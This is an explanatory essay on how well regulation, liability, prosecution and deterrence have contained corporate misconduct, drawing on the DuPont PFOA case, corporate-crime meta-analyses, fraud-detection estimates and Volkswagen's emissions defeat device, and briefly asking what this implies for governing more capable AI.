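# How well law has contained corporate misconduct, and what the record suggests about more capable AI

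## What it means for law to contain a company

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a person. It owns assets, signs contracts, borrows money and answers lawsuits in its own name, and it can outlast its founders. Shareholders own it and elect a board of directors, which appoints the managers who run the business. The US Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, the guidance federal prosecutors follow when they consider charging a company, set out the duties of directors and officers. They owe shareholders a fiduciary duty, which means they must put the owners' interests ahead of their own. They also owe investors at large and consumers honest dealing in filings and public statements. The passage lists no duty to people who neither own shares nor buy the company's products, such as a family living downstream of its factory.

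That gap helps explain why harm can be profitable. Suppose a factory saves a million dollars a year by letting untreated waste run into a river, and people downstream suffer five million dollars' worth of illness. Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality. Because the company doesn't bear that cost, a manager who looks only at the accounts will keep dumping, even without malice. To contain the factory, law has to prevent the dumping, or stop it and keep it from starting again, whatever the managers would prefer. Containment is a stricter standard than punishment, because a company can pay a large fine and continue the harm.

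People apply the record of corporate misconduct to artificial intelligence for two reasons. First, companies build the most advanced AI systems, so the kinds of courts, agencies and statutes that dealt with tobacco and chemical companies will have to deal with AI developers too. Second, a corporation is itself an artificial agent, with more resources than any individual and goals that can diverge from the public's. Some writers even call corporations superintelligences. If law has kept such agents in check, perhaps it could do the same with AI systems more capable than any company. But law might restrain the developers and still be unable to restrain the systems.

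### One factory and the tools of law

Lawsuits have made public an unusually large number of internal documents about Washington Works, a chemical plant on the Ohio River in West Virginia. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used thousands of them to reconstruct a May 1984 meeting at the headquarters of DuPont, which then owned the plant. DuPont had used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon there since 1951. Its scientists knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down and built up in human blood, and its staff had just found it in local tap water. The executives could stop using PFOA, incinerate the waste, or carry on as before.

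The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, which Shapira and Zingales convert to $18.8 million in 1984 terms. They put the harm to health at $369 million, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts. That estimate includes 21 additional kidney cancers for each year of exposure, which looks high for this population, but even a tenth of the total would exceed the cost of the incinerator. DuPont did not build it, and more than doubled production. The documents contain no clear evidence that the executives consciously chose to hurt anyone. A memo of the meeting records a consensus that low-level exposure posed no health hazard, but omits key contrary findings. Still, using PFOA was worth about $1.1 billion in profits to the company, while the eventual sanctions were worth about $100 million in 1984 terms. The theory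 of penalties addresses how such distant and uncertain sanctions affect a manager.

Regulation consists of rules and inspections that public bodies apply before anyone has proved harm. The Clean Water Act of 1972 bans discharging a pollutant from a pipe into American rivers without a permit. From 2013 the plant replaced PFOA with a related chemical, HFPO-DA (also known as GenX), and in 2015 DuPont spun the plant off into a new company, Chemours. From 2022, West Virginia's permit capped HFPO-DA at 2,300 parts per trillion on any given day. A discharge of 2,400 would violate the permit even if it harmed no one downstream. Judge Quattlebaum (2026), writing for a federal appeals court in *West Virginia Rivers Coalition, Inc. v. The Chemours Company FC, LLC*, explained that the state set its limits by starting from 140 parts per trillion, the level it thought protective of health, and allowing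 for dilution in the river and treatment at the waterworks.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. The Tennants, a farming family whose cattle died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill, sued the company and settled in 2001. Area residents then sued as a group over their drinking water, and in 2017 DuPont settled about 3,500 individual claims for $670.7 million. These claimants need not show that the company broke a permit, but they usually have to connect the chemical with an injury. That is hard when the injury is a common disease and nobody outside the industry has studied the chemical.

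In a criminal prosecution, the state seeks to punish. A company can form an intention or sign a false report only through people, so American law attributes some of their crimes to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Criminal Liability* explains that a company can be criminally liable for the crimes of its employees and agents, who ordinarily face charges as well. According to the Department of Justice, prosecutors must show that the employee acted within the scope of the job and meant at least partly to benefit the company. If a supervisor falsified a plant's discharge reports to keep the line running, the company could be prosecuted along with the supervisor, and a written policy against falsification would not necessarily protect it.

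Litigation is the court process through which governments or victims enforce rules and liability. Private parties can sue to enforce either one. The Tennants sued for compensation. In December 2024 the West Virginia Rivers Coalition, a nonprofit with about 1,000 members, sued to enforce the permit. The Clean Water Act lets any citizen with an interest do this after 60 days' notice, unless the state or the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is already diligently pursuing the violator in court. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia's summary in *West Virginia Rivers Coalition, Inc. v. The Chemours Company FC, LLC* (2025), the complaint alleged 199 breaches and sought civil penalties of up to $66,712 a day for each.

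Regulation and liability have different weaknesses. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identified four considerations for choosing between them: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the danger, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether it would be sued, and what each system costs to administer. At Washington Works these considerations conflicted. DuPont knew far more about PFOA than any agency did, which by itself favours liability, since a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to use what it knows. But neighbours who have never heard of a chemical do not sue over it, which favours regulation. An agency that knows as little as the neighbours cannot write a good rule, so a company that keeps its knowledge to itself can weaken both regulation and liability.

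### The six steps

If a company would rather carry on, six things have to go right before law contains it:

1. People outside the company recognise the harm.
2. A rule or a ground of liability covers it.
3. Someone detects the breach.
4. A court or agency imposes a sanction.
5. The company pays the sanction.
6. The company changes its conduct.

Managers may comply earlier because they fear the remaining steps. This is deterrence, and it works only to the extent that they believe those steps would follow.

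If each of the six steps had an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, all six would succeed about 26% of the time. Real steps are not independent, since an agency that overlooks a harm will probably overlook the breach as well, so the true figure is harder to calculate. But the example still shows how a legal system can look respectable at every step and fail often.

Just recognising the harm from PFOA took decades. DuPont's chief toxicologist had found enlarged livers in rats and rabbits by the early 1960s. In the early 1980s the company monitored seven babies of women who worked with the chemical, and two had eye and nostril defects. DuPont moved its female workers out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the neighbours, who learned almost nothing until the early 2000s. There was also no effective rule. When Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976,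 it left chemicals already on the market alone unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk, and DuPont held that evidence in its own files.

According to Shapira and Zingales, detection depended on several strokes of luck. The Tennants had a family connection to Robert Bilott, a lawyer who usually defended chemical companies. DuPont's own lawyers had written candid emails without realising that the other side could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Sanctions began with a state fine of $200,000 in 1997 and became large only in 2017. DuPont did pay, but by then it had moved the plant into a separate company, which can put assets out of claimants' reach. The steps need not come in order, since DuPont had stopped using PFOA by 2013, shortly after an independent science panel linked the chemical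 to six diseases and four years before the biggest settlement.

Regulators completed the early steps easily for the replacement chemical, but enforcement stalled. Officials had recognised a danger and written limits into the permit. Detecting violations didn't depend on luck, because Chemours measured its own discharges and reported them every month. In 2024 it exceeded at least one limit in nine months out of twelve, despite an April 2023 consent order with the EPA. In August 2025 District Judge Joseph Goodwin ordered it to comply at once, if necessary by shutting down temporarily. The appeals court vacated his order in June 2026. A plaintiff seeking a pretrial injunction must show irreparable harm, and Quattlebaum held that Goodwin's finding of such harm rested on errors of law and fact. The harm must fall on the party seeking the order, not just on the public (Mountain State Spotlight,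 2026), and a permit breach does not automatically count.

Chemours's conduct seems to have changed anyway. The company told the newspaper that it had complied since August 2025 and would continue to do so. In May of that year, it had argued in court that regular compliance would take more than two years. By July, it had routed contaminated condensation from rooftop units and a roof drain into an existing treatment system, and it reported that concentrations fell sharply. Chemours faced both the EPA order and the lawsuit in those months, so it is hard to say which prompted the change. I would not give much weight to the company's own forecast of how long a remedy must take.

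### Four measures of success

Whether law worked at Washington Works depends on how one measures success. Four measures matter: how much harm law prevented, how quickly it acted, how fully it compensated the victims, and whether the practice recurred.

Of the four, compensation went best in the PFOA case. The 2017 settlement comes to roughly $190,000 per claimant, which is substantial but well below the $1.6 million to $12.5 million that the first few trials had produced. An earlier settlement had added a reported $107 million, along with a health study and medical monitoring valued at around $350 million. Prevention went badly. The plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA by 2003, and by 2012 doctors had diagnosed 3,500 of the 70,000 exposed residents with one of the linked diseases (some of whom would have fallen ill regardless). The process was also slow, with 33 years passing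 between the 1984 meeting and the large payments. Shapira and Zingales remark that the case looks at first like a model of American litigation, complete with a Hollywood film. That impression leaves out the years before the lawsuit.

The HFPO-DA dispute is nearly the opposite case. Chemours reported that it came into compliance about three years after the 2022 limits, which is quick by comparison. No one has received compensation so far, and the coalition's suit seeks penalties, an injunction and environmental repair, but no damages for residents. The amount of harm at stake is still disputed. Treated tap water in Lubeck, a town less than three miles downstream, never exceeded West Virginia's goal of 140 parts per trillion, but it sometimes exceeded the limit of 10 that the EPA adopted in 2024. That limit cannot take effect before 2029, and the EPA has since asked a court to cancel it.

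Recurrence is harder to judge because it depends on how broadly the practice is defined. DuPont gave up PFOA for good, which ended the practice in the narrow sense. But the release of persistent chemicals from the same family into the Ohio River continued under a new name and a new owner.

### The selection problem

If the executives had paid for the incinerator in 1984, there would probably have been no class action, no film and nothing for Shapira and Zingales to study. Harm that law prevents leaves little record, so the public judges law by the scandals, which leave court files, hearings and books. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Breakdown in the United States* summarises a chapter in which two scholars of regulation, Carrigan and Coglianese, argue that critics and lawmakers typically blame regulation first after a national disaster. The disasters in The Regulatory Review's *Assessing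 Regulations in the Wake of Disaster* include an oil-rig explosion that released 4.9 million barrels into the Gulf and a mine blast that killed 29 people. There is no comparable list of rigs and mines where an inspector's visit prevented an explosion.

This makes the record look worse than the truth. Misconduct that nobody discovers also leaves no public trace, which has the opposite effect. The PFOA case nearly stayed hidden in this way. Shapira and Zingales count four unlikely events behind DuPont's exposure and punishment, and observe that four independent events with even odds would coincide only 6.25% of the time. At those odds, fifteen similar companies would escape for each one exposed and punished. The even odds are an illustration, so fifteen is not an estimate, but nobody has a good way to show that the real number is small.

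We have no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Famous cases often show in great detail how a step fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does. Shapira and Zingales accordingly make no statistical claim about how common pollution like DuPont's is, and they chose DuPont because a rich, respected company with a long planning horizon seemed among the least likely to pollute as it did. Estimating a rate takes evidence that does not depend on scandal, such as inspections of randomly chosen companies or comparisons of the same industry before and after a rule took effect.

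## How penalties deter companies

Deterrence depends on managers expecting an offence to cost more than it earns. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, gave this idea its standard economic form. He assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. On this view, offenders can have the same motives as other people but face different costs and benefits.

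### The deterrence condition

Becker wrote about persons, but his model is easy to adapt to a company that cares only about its average profit. Let G be what the company gains from an offence, F the penalty, and p the chance of having to pay it. If the company escapes, it keeps G. If it has to pay, it ends up with G − F. Weighting each outcome by its chance gives the expected profit:

(1 − p) × G + p × (G − F) = G − pF

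An offence loses money on average when the expected penalty, pF, exceeds the gain, G, so a profit-maximising company will not commit it. F includes everything the company loses by getting caught, such as fines, damages and lost customers. The chance of being penalised, p, is lower than the detection rate because some companies are investigated but never pay. The examples here ignore that difference.

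Suppose an offence earns a company $100 million and one in three such offences is detected. To deter the company, the penalty must exceed $300 million. A $200 million fine would look severe because it is twice the profit, but a company that kept offending would still earn about $33 million per offence on average. Nobody can observe the detection rate directly, so courts must rely on an estimate to set a deterrent fine.

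If a company is indifferent to risk, only the expected fine matters, which is the probability of being fined multiplied by the size of the fine. A one-in-three chance of losing $300 million deters it as much as a one-in-thirty chance of losing $3 billion. Investigators and courts are expensive, whereas a fine only moves money from one party to another, so it seems to follow that a government should employ few inspectors and impose enormous fines. Becker, who derived this result, also noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh. Enormous fines also exceed what some companies can pay. A company worth $1 billion can't pay $3 billion, so the extra $2 billion doesn't deter it.

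Becker also wanted to minimise society's total loss from offences, including the cost of catching and punishing offenders, which is a different aim from containing companies. He accepted that some offences should go ahead. A penalty equal to the harm will stop a company only if the harm exceeds the gain. If DuPont had been certain to pay $369 million for Washington Works, Shapira and Zingales's estimate of the harm to health, the $18.8 million incinerator would clearly have been worth buying. But that penalty would not have persuaded DuPont to give up PFOA altogether, because the chemical was worth about $1.1 billion to the company. To guarantee that a company stops, the expected penalty has to exceed the gain, however large.

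### Penalties that arrive late

A penalty due in twenty years costs a company less than an immediate one, because the company can invest the money in the meantime. At a return of 8% a year, a dollar grows to about $4.66 in twenty years, so a $300 million penalty due then costs about $64 million today. If the company also has a two-in-three chance of escaping the penalty, the expected cost falls to about $21 million, compared with a gain of $100 million now.

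The penalty would have to exceed $1.4 billion to restore deterrence by size alone. Imposing it sooner would also help. If the same $300 million fell due after five years, the expected penalty would be about $68 million, more than three times as much as with the longer delay. A court could also cancel the effect of delay by adding interest at the rate the company earns on its investments, but this would not reduce the company's chance of escaping the penalty.

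In the PFOA case, even a large sanction was a weak deterrent because it could seem unlikely. DuPont's eventual sanctions were about $100 million after discounting for the long wait, more than five times the cost of the incinerator. Even if the incinerator would have prevented all of those sanctions, building it made financial sense only if the executives put the chance of incurring them above roughly 19%. At the 6.25% chance used in Shapira and Zingales's illustration, the expected penalty was only about $6 million.

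### Choosing between regulation and liability

The law can penalize a company for causing harm or for breaking a rule meant to prevent it. Shavell's four considerations help predict which approach will work better: knowledge, ability to pay, the chance of a lawsuit, and administrative cost.

If a precaution costs a factory $1 million a year and prevents $5 million of harm, an owner who expects to pay for all the harm will take it, even if no official knows it exists. But he will stop once he expects to pay for less than a fifth of the harm. That could happen if the factory has too few assets to pay, or if most victims never sue, perhaps because their illness appears decades later or each has lost too little to hire a lawyer.

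A rule that requires the precaution avoids both problems, because an inspector can act before anyone falls ill and while the factory still has money to spend. But the agency has to know enough to write the rule. If it imposes the same precaution on a second factory, where it would prevent only $200,000 of harm, it wastes $800,000 a year. Rules can also cost more to administer, because inspectors have to visit careful and careless factories alike, whereas a court gets involved only after something has gone wrong.

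Liability therefore suits harms that victims can easily trace to a company able to pay for them, especially when outsiders know little about how to prevent them. Regulation suits dangers that an agency can understand but that victims are unlikely to sue over, or that could cause more damage than the company could pay for. Shavell thought that society broadly followed this pattern, with little regulation of the activities behind a typical private injury suit and a lot of regulation of activities that pose serious risks to health or the environment. But regulation can be the right tool for a danger and still arrive decades late, as it did for PFOA.

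Companies usually face both regulation and liability. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, regulation alone fails to reduce risk by the right amount because the regulator doesn't know enough, and liability alone fails because companies may escape suit or be unable to pay. Using both is generally better. A rule can set a minimum based on what the regulator knows, and the threat of a lawsuit gives a company some reason to go further when it knows of a danger the regulator has missed.

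### The manager who decides

An offence can be against a company's interests and still benefit the manager who chooses it, because shareholders pay most of the penalty. Suppose the manager behind the $100 million offence receives a bonus of 1% of the gain, or $1 million, and retires ten years later. If the penalty arrives after twenty years, the manager may lose nothing, even if the company pays $2 billion.

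Shareholders could correct this by dismissing managers who expose them to penalties, or by taking back their bonuses. A falling share price would give them a reason to act in time. But Coffee (2022) argues in *Crime and the Corporation* that corporate fines seldom affect a company's share price, even when they set records. The fines could be small relative to the company's value, or investors could have already accounted for them when the investigation became public. If the second explanation is right, shareholders felt the loss earlier, and fines may deter better than the share price reaction suggests. Coffee concludes that corporate criminal liability could be critical to deterrence but largely fails today.

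Personal liability penalizes the person who makes the choice. If a manager stands to gain a $1 million bonus and has a one-in-three chance of being punished, deterring him takes a penalty equivalent to a loss of just over $3 million, a hundredth of what it takes to deter the company. Prison is especially suitable because the company cannot serve the sentence for him. Becker measured the cost of prison as the earnings and consumption a prisoner gives up, plus the value he places on his freedom, so a given sentence generally costs a highly paid executive more than it costs most people.

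The drawback of personal liability is that a particular manager may be much less likely to be punished than the company. Several departments may have contributed to a decision, and prosecutors have to prove what each defendant knew and did. In 2015 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy that gave priority to prosecuting individuals. Even so, according to *How to Punish a Corporation*, a commentary that draws on social and behavioural science, executives are still rarely punished, and the punishment is often too weak. Relying on personal liability alone would also give the company little reason to look for offences among its own staff, even though it holds the records and can watch employees more closely than any prosecutor can.

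Some psychologists and lawyers doubt that managers make these calculations. *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) draws on research suggesting that people unconsciously distort their view of a choice so that they can profit from it and still think themselves ethical. A manager who has convinced himself that a chemical is harmless will not ask how likely he is to go to prison for releasing it. DuPont's one-sided memo of the 1984 meeting fits this account, but it would also fit a deliberate effort to keep contrary findings off the record. If the psychological account is right, the law has to make it hard for managers to ignore that a choice is wrong when they make it, and a larger fine may not do that.

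### What the studies have found

Yeager writes in *The Elusive Deterrence of Corporate Crime* that scientists know surprisingly little about whether corporate offences are among the easiest to deter. He says people have long assumed they should be, because companies exist to pursue gain rationally. Most research on corporate crime still consists of case studies of sensational events.

Simpson, Rorie and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to assemble the statistical evidence in *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), a review for the Campbell Collaboration, which produces research summaries on social policy. They searched 41 databases and other sources for studies published before 2012 and included 106. Some were experiments or surveys that asked people whether they would commit a hypothetical offence. Others compared official records of pollution, safety violations or injuries. To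 be included, a study had to compare groups or periods with and without some legal measure, or report how offending varied with the strength of that measure.

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Simpson and colleagues calculated separate averages by type of measure, by whether the offenders were individuals, companies or whole areas, and by whether the researchers had followed them over time. They also separated group comparisons from correlations. Group comparisons give the difference in offending between companies with and without a measure, in standard deviations. Correlations describe how closely offending follows the strength of a measure, on a scale from −1 to 1. Positive numbers mean less offending. The main company-level results come from studies that compared companies at a single point in time.

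| Measure | Effects pooled | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws (group comparisons) | 5 | 0.021 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Punitive sanctions (correlations) | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Punitive sanctions (group comparisons) | 5 | 0.204 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
| Regulatory policies (correlations) | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Regulatory policies (group comparisons) | 8 | 0.871 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
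| Several measures together (correlations) | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Punitive sanctions, such as fines, prosecutions and prison terms, showed no reliable effect on companies or individuals when used on their own. Even if the correlation of 0.083 is real, differences in sanctions would account for less than 1% of the variation in offending. Across the whole review, 16 of 25 averages pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 25, so four is weak evidence of deterrence.

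The results for regulatory policies, such as inspections, are contradictory. The group comparisons show a large reduction in offending, while the correlations weakly link these policies to more offending. The review's conclusion that no such effect was significant overlooks the large company-level result. Simpson and colleagues speculate that beyond some point regulation provokes defiance. Another possible explanation is that agencies tend to inspect companies they already suspect, and inspectors find violations that would otherwise stay hidden. More inspections can therefore coincide with more recorded offences even if they improve conduct. Inspecting randomly chosen companies avoids the first of these problems.

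Combined measures did better, with small but significant effects on both individuals and companies, and Simpson and colleagues consider the approach promising. The evidence for combinations is steadier, but it doesn't show that they are much stronger than punitive sanctions. The company-level averages are 0.114 for combined measures and 0.083 for punitive sanctions, and the two intervals overlap almost entirely. The combined category also includes studies that merely blended several things into one score, for example by adding a person's answers about the likelihood of prosecution to his answers about the likelihood of inspection. Such studies don't test whether a package of measures works better than its parts.

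The review also gives reason to distrust the positive results. In the few categories where Simpson and colleagues could make the comparison, experiments found weaker deterrence than other designs. Studies of punitive sanctions found less deterrence when they adjusted for other differences between offenders. For instance, a prosecuted company also gets bad publicity, which may be what changes its behaviour. Older studies usually found larger effects than newer ones, as did studies that used self-reports instead of official data. However, official data miss offences that nobody discovers.

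The review also does not settle whether it is better to punish the manager or the company. Punitive sanctions for financial offences were associated with less offending in studies of companies, but with more offending in some studies of individuals. Simpson and colleagues treat this only as a hint that punishing companies may work better. The studies of individuals rely more on what people say they would do, so the type of data may explain part of the difference.

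*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which shares four authors with the earlier review, pooled 80 effect sizes from 58 studies of laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policies and multiple treatments. Among the single measures, only regulatory policies significantly reduced offending by companies, and not in every type of study. Multiple treatments again had a consistent effect on both individuals and companies. Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend consistent inspections with a cooperative or educational element, as part of a mixture of measures. Because the two reviews share authors and cover much the same literature, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews would be. An evidence map by 3ie, an organisation that assesses research on development policy, lists the 2016 review as low confidence.

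Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, finds their conclusions credible within the limits of the data, though he has long advocated a similar mixture of punishment and persuasion. More usefully, he argues that researchers should measure injuries, because the public cares more about whether workers get hurt than about whether a factory complies with safety rules. He points to other studies that link inspections with lower injury or accident rates. Counting injuries also reduces the distortion that arises when inspections uncover more violations and so raise the recorded number.

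### Reading the null results

CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates ways of preventing crime, lists corporate deterrence strategies as "Ineffective" based on null results, meaning effects that researchers could not distinguish from zero. For laws, it relies on the five company-level studies in the 2014 review and concludes that laws did not reduce corporate crime. But those studies showed a small reduction that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054, against a threshold of 0.05). For regulation, the site cites the 18 correlations and omits the eight group comparisons that found a large effect.

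The intervals are more informative than the labels. The interval for laws ends at 0.04 standard deviations, so the studies, taken at face value, rule out a large average effect. The interval for group comparisons of punitive sanctions runs from a huge increase in offending to a huge reduction, so we can learn almost nothing from those comparisons. It would therefore be a mistake to treat both results as evidence that deterrence fails.

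These studies also compare companies that face more enforcement with companies that face less, usually within a legal system that threatens all of them with prosecution. If that threat restrains every company equally, the comparison can't detect its effect. Finding no effect from an extra fine or a new statute therefore does not mean that companies would behave just as well without any penalties.

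If deterrence theory is right, raising low penalties will often have no effect. In the example with a $100 million gain and a one-in-three chance of detection, raising the penalty from $50 million to $250 million would not deter a perfectly rational company, because the expected penalty would still be less than the gain. A theory that could be used to explain away every null result would be of little use, so researchers need to test it with penalties above the threshold, which is $300 million in this example.

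Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson (2020), in *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence*, planned to extend the Campbell review to studies published from 2012 to 2018 and to ask whether large and small companies respond differently. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), a compliance handbook chapter that relies heavily on a meta-analysis of this research, concludes that new laws alone are ineffective and that regulatory sanctions have wildly inconsistent effects on companies. It finds some support for fines, but only when they are very high, as the deterrence condition predicts. The effect also seems to be short-lived. The condition does not explain this unless managers come to think detection less likely as the memory of a fine fades, or new managers arrive who never feared one.

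## How much misconduct is detected

Official records cannot supply the detection rate, because they list only the offences that came to light. Researchers have to work backwards. Writing Pr for probability, the share of companies that commit fraud is:

Pr(fraud) = Pr(fraud and caught) / Pr(caught given fraud)

If 3% of companies commit frauds that are detected, and one fraud in three is detected, then 9% of companies commit fraud. If half of all frauds are detected, the figure is 6%. Researchers can count the known frauds in court files, but the chance of detection is much harder to measure because it depends on how many frauds went undetected.

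### The Arthur Andersen comparison

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) avoids this problem by using a natural experiment. In 2001 Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed US companies. Late that year, the scandal at the energy company Enron, an Andersen client, put Andersen's other clients under suspicion. They had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons not to take on an existing fraud. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, and journalists were also looking for similar frauds at these companies. Nobody had foreseen this, so managers could not have cleaned up their accounts in advance.

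The study covers 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. Dyck and colleagues counted the frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. They assumed that fraud had been equally common in both groups and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients. If both assumptions hold, the rate of exposed fraud at the former Andersen clients is the true rate of fraud, and the rate at the other companies is the part that normally comes to light. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the detection rate.

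One of the study's four measures is restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Excluding clerical errors, about 14.4% of former Andersen clients had to restate, compared with 4.9% of other companies, so about a third of such misreporting normally comes to light. The counts below are calculated from the totals and ratios the study reports.

| Measure | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Detection rate |
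|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Restatements | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| All securities fraud settlements | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| Accounting cases brought by the federal securities regulator | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

Dyck and colleagues trust the first two measures most, because a new auditor is well placed to find false accounts. Pooling those two gives their best estimate of the detection rate, 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.45.

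Securities fraud means misleading investors about something important. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33, the estimated share of frauds that come to light, suggests that 10% of large companies were committing fraud, with an interval from 7% to 14%. For restatements, the same calculation raises the observed 13.5% to an estimated 41% of companies misreporting their accounts. Dyck and colleagues warn against reading the 41% as severe misreporting, since they could not filter out minor errors.

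### Testing the assumptions

The comparison would understate the detection rate if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues checked for this on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no significant sign of it. Andersen's clients had more debt and included more utilities and fewer banks, but their scores on two standard measures of suspicious accounting were, if anything, lower. They restated their accounts slightly more often in those years (16.4% against 13.7%), but the difference could easily be chance. Even if it were real, adjusting for it would raise the estimated detection rate for restatements only from 0.34 to about 0.40.

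The estimate for auditor-exposed fraud is less robust because it rests on 21 cases. When Dyck and colleagues left out communication and transport companies, it rose from 0.29 to 0.59 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from full detection. The restatement figure stayed between 0.30 and 0.40 whichever industry or region they removed, so it deserves more weight.

They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded, and found no significant difference between the two groups. For securities fraud, though, the ratio was still 0.63, based on 53 cases. That is too few to rule out that Andersen's clients were somewhat more prone to it.

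The added scrutiny almost certainly missed some frauds, so the estimate, which assumes it exposed them all, understates how common fraud is. If the new auditors and journalists found only 80% of the frauds, the true detection rate would be about 0.27, and nearly 13% of companies would be committing securities fraud. The Enron scandal probably also led to closer checks on companies that had never used Andersen, which would further inflate the estimate of normal detection.

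The estimate could also err in the other direction. A nervous new auditor might demand a restatement that another auditor would have let pass, and lawyers might sue a company because of its association with Andersen. "Fraud" here means an allegation that ended in a settlement, so no court established that anyone intended to deceive. Dyck and colleagues excluded dismissed cases and settlements below $3 million to remove frivolous suits, but a company can pay more than that to end a weak case.

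The headline figure of 10% also depends on which detection rate is used. The rate for securities fraud was 0.47, which would put the share of companies committing it at 7.2%. Dyck and colleagues used 0.33 because these cases include matters an auditor would struggle to find. Their example is Sotheby's, the auction house, whose shareholders sued because it had not told them that its revenue depended on price-fixing. The view that 0.47 is too high for such cases is reasonable, but the experiment cannot establish that 0.33 is right. A cautious estimate is that at least 7% of large companies were committing securities fraud, if the settled allegations were sound.

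At a detection rate of one-third, the deterrence condition requires a penalty of more than three times the gain, but fraud may already cost shareholders more than it earns them. Dyck and colleagues use earlier estimates that a company loses about 25% of its share value when a fraud comes to light and about 11% when it stays hidden. The 11% figure is uncertain because it measures how much companies with suspicious accounts underperformed, and some of them may just have been weak businesses. But if fraud costs the owners this much, its frequency suggests that the managers who choose it are not acting in the owners' interest.

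### Who uncovers fraud

The same three economists had already studied who brings fraud to light in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), which examined the reported cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They concluded that employees, the media and industry regulators played a part in detection, which did not rely only on investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices the stock market.

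Of 216 fraud cases, the companies' internal governance exposed 64 and outsiders or employees exposed 152, according to the magazine Business Ethics (2010). Employees exposed 17%, short sellers 15%, analysts 14%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 11% and the SEC 7%. With a few smaller groups included, these shares add up to about 100%, so they must refer to the 152 cases. Employees therefore exposed roughly 26 frauds, or 12% of all 216.

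Without employees' reports, a detection rate of 33% would fall to about 29%, assuming none of those 26 frauds would have emerged otherwise. That probably understates employees' importance, since a journalist or analyst credited with exposing a fraud may have started from an employee's tip. The breakdown also covers only exposed frauds, and employees may well know about many of the others and keep quiet.

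Among the employees who came forward under their own names, 82% alleged that they were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly altered. Financial rewards can offset this deterrent. In an earlier draft of the study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) reported that rewards for exposing frauds against the government influenced detection without increasing frivolous suits, and they suggested extending them to corporate fraud in general.

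Tips also help only if someone acts on them. Dyck and colleagues note that the SEC received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff, who ran a notorious investment fraud, and failed to act on them.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

Ordinary fraud goes undetected when nobody looks closely enough. Volkswagen passed official emissions tests for years because it had designed its diesel cars to run differently during the tests.

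In a laboratory emissions test, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed speed profile and instruments measure the exhaust. The profile is public so that any laboratory can repeat the test. The main American profile lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues used engine software and leaked technical documents to work out how Volkswagen exploited the published profile.

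If the temperatures and air pressure were within a normal range when the engine started, the software set the car to a clean mode under the label "acoustic condition". It then compared the distance travelled over time with upper and lower limits around the known test profiles. Once the car was outside the limits for every profile, the software switched to a dirtier mode for normal driving, in which nitrogen oxide emissions could reach 40 times the legal limit.

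The software didn't need to identify tests with certainty. It kept the car in clean mode until it had ruled out a test, because only treating a test as ordinary driving could expose the company. If it treated a road trip as a test, the car ran clean for longer than necessary.

Volkswagen's method became more elaborate over time. The distance check first appears in software dated May 2007, and by 2009 it covered seven profiles. Later versions had ten. Three of these also ruled out a test if the steering wheel was turned more than 20 degrees for about a second, because a car being tested on rollers doesn't need steering. Contag and colleagues examined 926 versions of the software and found potential defeat devices in 406. They also found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the engine computers, had written the code. They identified a simpler, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X.

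The motive was commercial. Recirculating exhaust gas through the engine cuts nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which clogs the filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general that Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the standard was 120,000.

General Motors had cheated in this way in the early 1990s. It sold Cadillacs that ran on a richer fuel mixture, and exceeded carbon monoxide limits, whenever the air conditioning was on. Laboratories tested the cars with it off. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars, but the laboratory test still missed emissions that occurred only outside test conditions.

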